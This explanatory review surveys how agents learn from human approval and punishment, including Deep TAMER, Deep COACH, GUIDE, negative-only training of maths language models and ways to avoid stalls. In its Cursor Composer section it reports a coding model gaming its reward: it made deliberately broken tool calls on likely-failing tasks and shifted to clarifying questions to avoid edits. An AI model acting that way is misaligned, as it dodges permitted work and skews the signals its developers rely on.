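In 2017 Warnell and colleagues extended TAMER to images with Deep TAMER, which they tested on the Atari game *Bowling*. The agent's state was the two most recent screens, or 51,200 numbers. To learn from so many inputs with only minutes of feedback, the researchers first trained an *autoencoder* on screens from random play. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses each state to a short code (here 100 numbers), and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the screens from the code. The encoder's 76,035 weights stayed fixed while the trainer gave feedback. Her feedback changed only a small network of about 2,000 weights that took the code as input. This network had two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the game's four actions.

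Because the encoder is fixed, a few early labels can't distort the image features. But the encoder learned to preserve whatever helps reconstruct an image, which may not be what the trainer cares about. Two screens that differ in a few pixels can get nearly the same code even if they require different actions, and the trainer's feedback can't change the code.

For each signal $h$ and each recent step, the network tries to reduce the loss

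$$\ell = c\,\big[\hat{R}_H(s,a)-h\big]^2$$

where $c$ is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step. Whereas the full version of TAMER scaled the label itself by this share, Deep TAMER pulls the prediction for every recent step toward the full signal and uses the share only to set how hard it pulls. In *Bowling*, the window ran from 0.2 to 4 seconds before the press, at about 20 steps per second. A single −1 therefore gave about 76 steps a target of −1. Later signals can correct the steps that didn't deserve it, but the first −1 of a session has no others to offset it.

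The researchers also stored every signal in a buffer, together with the steps it might refer to. The network learned from each new signal immediately, and every 10 steps it learned again from a random selection of stored ones. Trainers gave a signal about every 25 steps, so the network made two or three updates from stored feedback for each new signal. The buffer never discarded anything, so early signals were repeated most. In a session with 1,000 signals, each place in the random selection would hold the first signal about 19 times on average and the 500th fewer than twice. This repetition helps the network remember what it learned early on, but it also makes the network keep learning from a mistaken early −1. If the agent now avoids the punished action, no newer feedback on that action enters the buffer.

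Nine people each practised for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15. On average, the agents beat their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Every agent at least matched its trainer, and six did better. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in 15 minutes, and earlier agents of that kind had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training. Five other people trained agents with the original TAMER, and those agents also failed. Warnell and colleagues attributed this failure to TAMER's linear reward model, but they didn't test the parts of Deep TAMER separately, so the buffer may have mattered too.

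A stall would be easy to see in *Bowling* because the ball doesn't move until the agent takes the action "bowl". A −1 for a bad throw can be applied to the moment of release and discourage the agent from throwing at all. If any agent did stall, it recovered, since all nine ended up playing at least as well as their trainers. The researchers don't report how many signals were negative or whether any agent stopped throwing for a while.

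### Deep COACH

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam and colleagues adapted COACH, which changes the probabilities of actions directly, to work with images. Like Deep TAMER, their Deep COACH has a fixed encoder and a buffer. Each entry holds up to 10 steps and ends with a signal from the trainer. The agent always takes its most probable action, because the researchers thought random choices would confuse the trainer.

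To keep the agent from settling on an action too early, they added a term that rewards *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(s,a)\log\pi(s,a)$$

Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. The researchers gave this term a large weight of 1.5 to keep the action probabilities nearly equal, so that a few signals could change which action was most likely. Suppose an agent has three actions and learns with the simplest form of COACH, using a step size of 0.05. If the leading action has a probability of 36% and the others 32% each, three punishments are enough to make another action more likely, but if it has a probability of 98% and the others 1% each, it takes about 700.

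The ordinary COACH agent in the same study, which had the pre-trained image features but only a linear policy, had a problem similar to the second case. It occasionally became "locked" into repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change this. This failure differs from the stall in the robot example because the trainer was punishing what the agent did.

Entropy alone won't make a greedy agent retry a punished action, because evening out the probabilities narrows the gaps between actions without changing their order. Shrinkage has a similar effect on Nexi. The trainer still has to punish the alternative, but she needs fewer presses.

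The researchers tested Deep COACH in *Minecraft*, where an agent could move forward, rotate left or rotate right. In one task it had to reach a gold block in the centre of a room, and in the other it had to patrol the edge clockwise. It learned both in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 feedback signals. The early feedback in the gold-block task was overwhelmingly negative, so heavy punishment at the start didn't prevent the agent from learning. But two of the researchers did all the training, with only five trials of one task and three of the other, and the researchers didn't test Deep COACH without the entropy term.

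Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, though it needed many signals before its behaviour changed. On patrol it sometimes alternated endlessly between rotating left and rotating right. The researchers attribute this to overlapping credit windows, which assigned the same signals to both rotations. Misattributed feedback explains this stall better than early punishment does. Deep TAMER also sometimes forgot what it had learned and never recovered, even though it had a buffer.

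### Fifty trainers and a mouse pointer

Most earlier studies of neural networks with live trainers had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults with no experience of the tasks or the algorithm. Each participant rated the agent continuously from −1 to +1 by moving a mouse pointer over a scale. The agents learned a version of *Bowling*, a search for treasure in a maze they could only partly see, and a game of hide-and-seek against a fleeing opponent.

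The agent added the human rating to the task's own reward and learned to maximise the sum over time, with a discount factor of 0.99. By contrast, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER and Deep TAMER as methods that replace the task's reward with predicted human reward. When the two are added, the agent may still discover that a wrongly punished move leads to the treasure. A discount factor that high could also encourage an agent to go round in circles to collect praise, but each step in the maze tasks carried a penalty of 1 point, so even the highest possible rating would only have brought a step's total to 0.

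After 10 minutes of feedback, a network that had learned to imitate the trainer took over for another 10. In the two maze tasks, agents with human feedback had a success rate up to 30% higher than the same algorithm without it, and they outperformed an improved version of Deep TAMER by more. In *Bowling* all the methods did about equally well. People who scored higher on tests of skills such as mental rotation tended to train better agents. (The paper gives the correlation as 7.522, which must be a misprint because a correlation can't exceed 1.)

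After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE agents were already uncovering the maze faster than agents without a trainer. This suggests that the early ratings, including negative ones, didn't generally discourage exploration. But the comparison covers only the 15 trainers with the highest test scores, and a few agents could have stalled without it showing in the average.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used the same 50 people's ratings to improve how an agent performs after its trainer leaves. They found that trainers often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different times. They suspect that people reward exploration at first and expect results later, but the examples show only that ratings varied, not that they generally became stricter.

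Their method compares ratings within windows of about five seconds, which leaves little time for the trainer's standards to change. Each window holds 10 ratings, which gives 45 pairs. If a trainer rated one moment −0.9 and the next −0.6, the model learns that the second was better, just as it would from ratings of +0.2 and +0.5. Harsh ratings in the first minute therefore no longer count as punishment for everything the agent did in that minute. However, if every moment in a window was equally bad, the model learns nothing from it.

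With the 15 trainers who had the highest test scores, this method beat GUIDE in all three tasks. With all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure task until Ji and Chen combined the 50 reward models by letting them vote on each pair. The voting version did best overall and beat a reward function written by experts in both maze tasks. But the comparisons only affect training after the trainer has left, so they could not prevent any harm from early punishment during the live session, which was the same as in GUIDE.

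Neither study measured the effect of early negative feedback. Their data include each trainer's ratings over time, so researchers could get a first indication by checking whether agents that received harsher ratings in the first minute explored less in the next few minutes. This wouldn't prove that punishment was the cause, because agents that perform badly in the first minute also receive harsher ratings.

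More recent work has the same gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) trained simulated agents on signals decoded from people's brains. These agents did better than those that learned only from a sparse task reward, but the two groups differed little in the first 50,000 steps. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of negative and positive signals. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded behaviour, so a low rating couldn't change what they saw next.

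*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) tested when people give negative feedback to a robot. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates while a robot moved around them, and gave it a thumbs up or down for whether it kept enough distance. People who could give feedback whenever they wanted did so about 5 times on average, and 78% of it was positive. Those prompted at fixed points responded about 9 times, and 93% of their feedback was positive. The freely timed feedback was also a much better match for how safe people later said they had felt.

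A robot that asks for feedback on a schedule may therefore receive fewer punishments, but miss some that it needs. Part of the difference could come from the timing of the prompts, which appeared just after the robot finished a delivery. The robot also learned nothing from the answers, so the experiment can't show how either pattern of feedback would affect a learner.

### Why lowering one output raises others

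Language models receive negative feedback too. When a person or a program disapproves of an output, training can lower its probability. A language model gives each possible next word or word fragment a score $z$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$\pi_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so when one falls, at least one other has to rise. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out how the scores change after a punishment. If output $y$ gets a −1, the changes are

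$$\Delta z_y=-\eta\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y),\qquad \Delta z_v=+\eta\,\pi_v\pi_y\ \text{ for every other output } v$$

where η is the step size. Every other score rises in proportion to that output's current probability. The table applies the rule to three outputs with a step size of 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After one punishment of A | 50.4% | 38.3% | 11.3% |
| After one punishment of B | 67.5% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
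| After five punishments of B | 82.4% | 9.9% | 7.7% |

When B is punished, nearly all the benefit goes to A, which was already the most likely output. The probability of C falls, because its score rises much less than A's. For small steps, an unpunished output becomes more likely only if its probability plus that of the punished output is greater than the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.46 at the start of this example. If C is the right answer, punishing B makes C harder to find, even though every punishment was correct. If A is also wrong, the model will soon produce it and be punished for that too, which helps C.

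The rule also changes a near-certain output very little, because the factor $\pi_y(1-\pi_y)$ is only about 0.01 at a probability of 99%. Zhu and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a wrong answer contains many good words that the model shouldn't unlearn. For a trainer who wants to stop an agent from repeating one action, it would be the same obstacle that kept the COACH agent stuck in *Minecraft*.

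### Training on wrong answers alone

To find out what punishment contributes, Zhu and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 maths problems. A program checked each answer and gave it +1 or −1. One version of each model learned only from correct answers and another only from wrong ones. The researchers then measured how often a model solved a test problem at least once in a given number of attempts. Success over many attempts shows whether the model can still produce a variety of solutions. These are the results for the first model on the MATH test set:

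| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with the algorithm GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with the algorithm PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |

Punishment alone gave nearly the full improvement in first-attempt accuracy, without reducing the number of problems the model could eventually solve. Praise alone reduced that number. Praising one correct solution lowers the scores of all the others, including correct ones the model didn't happen to produce. Punishing a mistake leaves the choice among the remaining answers more open, and the punishment stops once the model no longer makes that mistake.

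On AIME 2025, a harder contest with only 30 problems, the version trained on wrong answers solved 16 problems (53.3%) within 256 attempts, compared with 14 (46.7%) for the original model and 13 (43.3%) for the version trained on correct answers. Zhu and colleagues got the best balance overall by training on both kinds of answer and giving the reward for correct answers a tenth of its usual weight.

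The effect of negative feedback also depends on the kind of wrong answer. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns much more from near misses than from random errors, and describes training a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning. One possible reason for the difference is that, under the softmax rule, punishing an answer whose probability is already near zero changes almost nothing.

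These results don't show that early punishment is harmless to a robot. The original model already solved 96.9% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so lowering the probability of wrong answers could bring out right ones that it was already able to produce. An untrained robot has no such ability. The models also sampled eight answers to each problem in every round of training, so an answer whose probability had fallen to 1% would still appear in about 8% of those rounds, whereas a greedy robot would never take the corresponding action. The feedback came from a program that checked answers consistently, while a human trainer can get bored. Even for language models the evidence is narrow, since both models come from the same family and all the tests were in maths.

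### Learning from users who reject suggestions

Feedback from a product's users is closer to that of a live trainer, because people judge what the model does while they work with it. Cursor makes a code editor in which a model called Tab suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with a reward of +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a user accepts a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

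$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model should make the suggestion only if $p$ is above 25%. The reward that Cursor really used was more complicated.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and users made about the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$). As its designers intended, the model mostly avoided suggestions that users would have rejected, though it may also have wrongly avoided some good ones.

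*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trained Composer, a model that writes and edits code on request. They turned users' responses into rewards and released a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so it could not be punished for code it didn't write. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell. The developers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function. They had already fixed a similar problem. At first they discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, and it learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative reward.

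This is the developers' own account, and they give no figure for the drop in edits. Composer's behaviour resembles that of a robot that stands still because "stay" has a prediction of 0 and every other action risks a −1, but the causes differ. The robot underestimates the reward it would get for moving, whereas Composer may have judged the risk correctly. Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk in the reward function that kept favouring questions however rarely the model edited. More feedback of the same kind would have made Composer's problem worse, while a single +1 might be enough to correct the robot.

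Users also had less control over what the model avoided than a trainer with two buttons has. They could reject a bad edit or complain about a needless question, but avoiding an edit was still advantageous under the original reward function. But Cursor could track the editing rate across all its users and see it fall, whereas someone training a single robot has to notice from its behaviour alone that it has stopped trying something.

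## Ways to keep punished actions within reach

A stall requires five conditions, so removing any one of them prevents it. Nexi's shrinkage weakens the punishment, and narrower generalisation keeps it from spreading. Policy shaping and COACH choose actions by probability, so a punished action usually keeps some chance of being chosen. Designers and trainers can also make the agent occasionally try low-ranked actions, collect feedback on actions it wouldn't choose, or lower the predicted reward for whatever it does instead of the punished action.

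### Trying actions that look second best

The simplest form of exploration is to pick a random action on a small share of steps. Suppose Nexi predicts −0.5 for driving forward and 0 for standing still, its highest prediction, and picks one of its four actions at random on 10% of steps. It then drives forward on 2.5% of steps, so the average wait is 40 steps, or about a minute at 1.5 seconds per step. In 8% of cases, the robot still hasn't driven forward after 100 steps. The robot also has to try driving forward when that is the right action. If the object is in front of Nexi only a quarter of the time, the average wait rises to 160 steps, or four minutes, which is close to the 4.7 minutes Knox took to teach the robot one entire behaviour.

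One praised trial is enough for Nexi's nearest-neighbour model, because the new +1 comes from the same state. A linear model with a step size of 0.2 needs two, since the first +1 raises the prediction from −0.5 to −0.2 and the second to 0.04.

The trainer doesn't know that the robot chose at random, so when it repeats an action she punished a minute ago, she may well take this for disobedience. If she presses −1 before she notices that the object is now in front, the retry makes the stall worse. Many other retries will happen where driving forward is wrong, and will rightly get −1. The robot also takes the remaining two actions on 5% of steps, and it will keep doing so after it has learned the task unless the designer lowers the rate over time. Deep COACH avoids random choices altogether because they could confuse the trainer.

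An agent can also explore without random choices if its predictions start high instead of at 0. Suppose all four predictions start at +1, the step size is 0.2, and the agent counts a step without a signal as 0. One −1 lowers the punished action to 0.6. If the trainer then says nothing, each of the other three actions falls to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 as the agent repeats it, so after nine silent steps the punished action ranks highest again. If the predictions had started at 0, the other actions would have stayed at 0 during the silence, above the punished one. The method fails if the trainer praises one of the alternatives, which then stays at +1. It also fails with a model like Nexi's, where an action's first label replaces its starting value. High starting predictions then guarantee only a first trial of each action, and they make the alternatives that the robot hasn't tried yet look even better.

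A more selective method adds a bonus to actions that the agent has seldom taken. A common form of this score, known as an upper confidence bound, is

$$\hat{R}_H(s,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has taken the action in similar states, $t$ is the total for all actions there, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose there are only two actions and $c$ is 0.5. Driving forward has one trial and a prediction of −0.5, while standing still has a prediction of 0. Once the robot has stood still nine times, driving forward scores 0.26 and standing still 0.25, so the robot drives forward. If the trainer punishes that retry and the prediction drops to −0.75, the next one comes only after more than 200 further steps. An action that deserves its punishment therefore bothers the trainer less and less. The designer has to keep a separate count for each action,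 which the uncertainty graph in Tetris didn't do.

### Judging an action before the robot takes it

*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a prototype in which Nexi says the name of its next action, such as "left", while still carrying out the current one. The trainer uses the two extra buttons to judge the announced action.

The algorithm keeps two credit windows, one for recent actions and one for recent announcements. When the trainer presses an announcement button, the algorithm divides that feedback among the recent announcements, using the same delay rule as for ordinary feedback. Suppose Nexi is turning left and has been announcing "forward" for over a second when the trainer presses +1 for the announcement. The +1 goes to driving forward in the predicted next state, and the left turn gets no credit. Examples from both windows go into the same training data.

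The paper presents this as a way to prevent bad behaviour. Knox, Breazeal and Stone expected experiments to show an improvement over ordinary TAMER, but had not yet run them.

In the prototype, the trainer couldn't use announcements to approve an action that the robot would otherwise avoid, because the robot announces only what it is about to do, and a greedy robot always plans its top-ranked action. The trainer can veto "stay" before the robot wastes time on it, which makes it quicker to punish the alternatives one by one. But she can also veto an action that the robot has never taken, so a mistaken −1 can now start a stall before the first trial. To let her approve an avoided action directly, the robot would also have to announce its second-ranked action as a suggestion.

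Thomaz and Breazeal similarly had their simulated cook, Sophie, look at the objects it might use next before it chose among them. Compared with trainers whose agent didn't do this, people gave more guidance when Sophie had many options and less when it had few. This suggests that trainers use such cues, although the experiment didn't test whether they would point the agent back to an action they had punished.

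### Asking the trainer

A robot can also ask about an action without planning to take it. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), simulated robots have to reach a goal without side effects such as breaking a vase. The robot groups states that have similar features. In each round it asks about at least one state from every group, and asks more about groups where the latest answers contradicted its earlier predictions. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predictions matched the answers and grows as they differ more. It then chooses a form of question, such as asking for approval, a correction or a ranking of two actions, by weighing how informative each form is, how much effort it takes the person and how likely they are to answer.

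The robot picks actions for its approval questions at random, not only from those it would take, so it can ask about a wrongly avoided action in any round. With three groups of states and Nexi's four actions, 12 well-chosen questions would cover each combination once. If the robot learned from one answer that driving forward was right after all, it would ask more about similar states.

In four simulated tasks, this method kept side effects as low as other ways of choosing questions did, or lower. It needed more answers to achieve this with approval questions than with corrections. A program generated the answers in three of the tasks, and in the fourth, the Atari game *Freeway*, they came from recordings of people's play and eye movements, so nobody trained these robots live. The method also assumes that every answer is immediate and accurate. The results therefore don't show how well a person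 could judge an action she hasn't seen.

In this design, corrections can also teach the robot to avoid acceptable actions. When the person replaces the robot's action with another, the robot assumes that every other action in that state is unacceptable. If turning left and driving forward would both have been fine and the person chooses the left turn, the robot learns to avoid driving forward, although nobody objected to it.

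### Showing the robot what to do

*Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022) measured how much corrections add to approval and disapproval. Twelve people trained a simulated robot arm that saw through a camera on its wrist. The arm first learned from 10 demonstrations, then attempted the task 100 times over about 20 minutes while a participant gave feedback. The table shows how often the arm succeeded afterwards. The arm trained with corrections alone also learned from the steps that the participant left uncorrected.

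| Task | Demonstrations only | With approval and disapproval | With corrections | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a microwave | 78% | 81% | 88% | 92% |
| Push a button | 25% | 41% | 92% | 94% |
| Take the lid off a saucepan | 28% | 42% | 80% | 91% |
| Unplug a charger | 20% | 32% | 81% | 90% |

Approval can only strengthen what the arm already does. To make a correction, the participant takes over the controls, so the arm carries out and learns from an action it wouldn't have chosen. In the version with both kinds of feedback, participants corrected between 14% and 21% of the steps and disapproved of 7% or fewer. They disapproved mainly when the arm had got into a position they couldn't steer it out of.

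Disapproval works differently here than in TAMER. The algorithm minimises

$$L=-q\,\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability density that the policy gives to the recorded action, and $q$ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. (Corrected steps get a larger weight, because there are fewer of them.) With $q$ at 0, the step has no effect on the policy. A mistaken disapproval therefore costs the arm one example but can't teach it to avoid the action. The drawback is that a bad habit fades only as better examples displace it. And because the version with approval and disapproval never lowered an action's probability directly, its poor results don't show that a learner like TAMER would have done equally badly.

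On a real robot arm, the combined method reached success rates of 78% to 98% in four tasks, with at most 41 minutes of training for each. The researchers did not test the version without corrections on the arm because it had performed too poorly in simulation to be safe. Corrections require a trainer who can steer the robot, a skill that learning from reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Undoing the last action

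Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (2007), treat a punishment as a comment on both what the agent has just done and what it should do next. One sensible next step is to undo the action. In an experiment on this idea, reported in Thomaz's 2006 doctoral thesis, Thomaz and Breazeal put two versions of Sophie online, and 97 non-experts each trained one. Both versions learned from punishment in the same way and normally chose actions at random, favouring those with higher values. But after a reward below −0.25, one version reversed its last action if it could, for example by putting down what it had just picked up or going back to where it had come from.

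| Average per training session | Standard version | Undo version | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 | < 0.001 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.40 | 3.87 | < 0.001 |
| Actions before the first success | 208.9 | 164.9 | 0.01 |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42.0 | 0.01 |
| Total actions | 255.7 | 224.2 | 0.095 |

The undo version failed much less often and reached its first success sooner. The difference in total actions could be due to chance.

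Undoing a wrongly punished action doesn't raise the prediction for it, and even makes the mistake worse because the agent also loses the progress it had made. But undoing makes the alternatives easier to punish. If Nexi turns left when it should drive forward, a −1 would make it turn back, so it would face the object again at its next choice. The rule can also make the agent repeat the punished action. Suppose the trainer mistakenly punishes a correct left turn, sees the robot turn back to the right, and punishes that too. The robot would then undo the right turn by turning left, whatever it predicts for that action.

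None of this helps with a robot that stands still, because "stay" has no opposite. In the version that learned the five behaviours, Nexi couldn't undo driving forward either, although the earlier prototype had an action for moving backward.

### A second source of reward

A programmed reward can lower the value of an alternative even when the trainer gives no feedback. In mountain car, the agent loses 1 point at every step, so a useless action gradually loses value as the agent repeats it. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tested eight ways to combine such a reward with what a TAMER agent had learned. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task with a programmed reward. They used two finished reward models from earlier mountain car trainers, a typical one and the best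 of 19, to guide the Sarsa(λ) algorithm for 500 episodes.

In the most successful method, the agent takes the action

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+w\,\hat{R}_H(s,a)\big]$$

where $Q$ comes from the programmed reward alone and the weight $w$ shrinks by 2% after every episode. It falls to about half after 34 episodes and to 13% after 100. Suppose $w$ starts at 100, the trainer's model gives a wrongly punished action −0.5 and its rival 0, and the punished action would really get the car to the top five steps sooner. The punishment outweighs this advantage by 50 points to 5 at first. After 114 episodes it counts for less than 5 points, and the agent switches, provided that it has explored enough to know about the five steps. A simulated car can wait that long, but a person training a robot can't.

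This method collected the most reward over the 500 episodes with both human models, and its final performance was among the best. It beat Sarsa on its own on both measures. The four weakest methods all lacked a weight that faded over time. Nearly all the methods that finished ahead of Sarsa were still ahead when the researchers gave Sarsa 1,000 episodes.

The experiment also showed a drawback of optimistic starting values. Sarsa alone did best over the 500 episodes when every value started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where all rewards are negative. With a human model, nearly every method did better with a pessimistic start of about −120. From 0 the values could only fall, so the actions the trainer had approved, which the agent took most often, soon looked worse than the ones she had disapproved. This would lead the agent to retry wrongly punished actions, but also rightly punished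 ones.

Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, let the trainer step in while the agent was already learning from the programmed reward. The weight $w$ now rose in states similar to those where the trainer had recently given feedback, and fell to a tenth of its value over about 100 episodes without feedback. Two of the researchers trained agents for 10 episodes, beginning at the start, after 20 episodes or after 60. The agents again did better than Sarsa alone, but the group trained after 60 episodes had easier starting positions, and its lead was no longer clear once the researchers allowed for them. When the researchers added the predicted human reward to the programmed reward, instead of using it only to choose actions, performance fell sharply within 50 episodes after the trainer had stopped and stayed low for about 100 more.

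A few of the human reward models in this study would, on their own, have kept the car looping forever from some starting positions. Agents that used such a model only to choose actions, and also learned from the programmed reward, averaged about 99 to 103 steps per episode. The same kind of agent averaged 98 to 104 steps with models that always reached the goal. The programmed reward therefore seems to have kept agents from getting stuck, although there were few such sessions and nothing shows that punishment caused the loops. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) extended the work to a second task and examined how sensitive the four best methods were to their settings.

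Someone has to write the programmed reward first, and Nexi had none. The human model's influence also fades, so if the trainer wants something that the programmed reward leaves out, the agent will eventually stop doing it.

### What the trainer can do

A trainer with only two buttons can still do a lot to prevent a stall, mainly by making an action's first signals positive. If the robot Nexi drives forward when the object is behind it, the trainer can carry the object round to the front and press +1 once driving forward is right, instead of pressing −1 straight away. Later punishments then have to outweigh some earlier praise.

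If the robot already avoids an action, she should put the object where that action is right and punish whatever else the robot does there, including standing still, pressing more than once per step if necessary. Prompt praise matters most when the robot finally tries the avoided action. Afterwards she should check that it still stops where it should, because the effect of punishing it for standing still may have spread to those places.

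She can also reward approximations. Suppose Nexi won't drive forward when the object is straight ahead but still does when it is slightly to one side. If she rewards driving forward there with +1, and that position is 0.2 from straight ahead on the model's scale, the prediction for driving forward when the object is straight ahead becomes 0.9. This holds as long as the new sample is the nearest one and the action has no more than three samples. Praise for a different action, such as turning toward the object, doesn't raise the prediction for driving forward and only helps bring the robot into a position where driving forward is right.

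All of this advice assumes that the trainer knows which state the robot is responding to. Knox and colleagues call this a problem of transparency, and an experiment reported by Thomaz and Breazeal suggests how much it matters. People taught another robot, Leonardo, the names of some buttons and then had it carry out a task with them. In one version, Leonardo looked at the button it inferred the person meant. If someone wanted to name the blue button but saw the robot looking at the red one, they could name the red one instead, so the label went to the right object. In the other version, people found out about such errors only when the robot acted on them. The task took 105 seconds on average with the gaze cues and 176 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.082). In sessions with at least two errors, it took 112 seconds with the cues and 293 without. With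 a screen showing the robot's estimate of the object's location, Nexi's trainer could check for similar errors before pressing −1.
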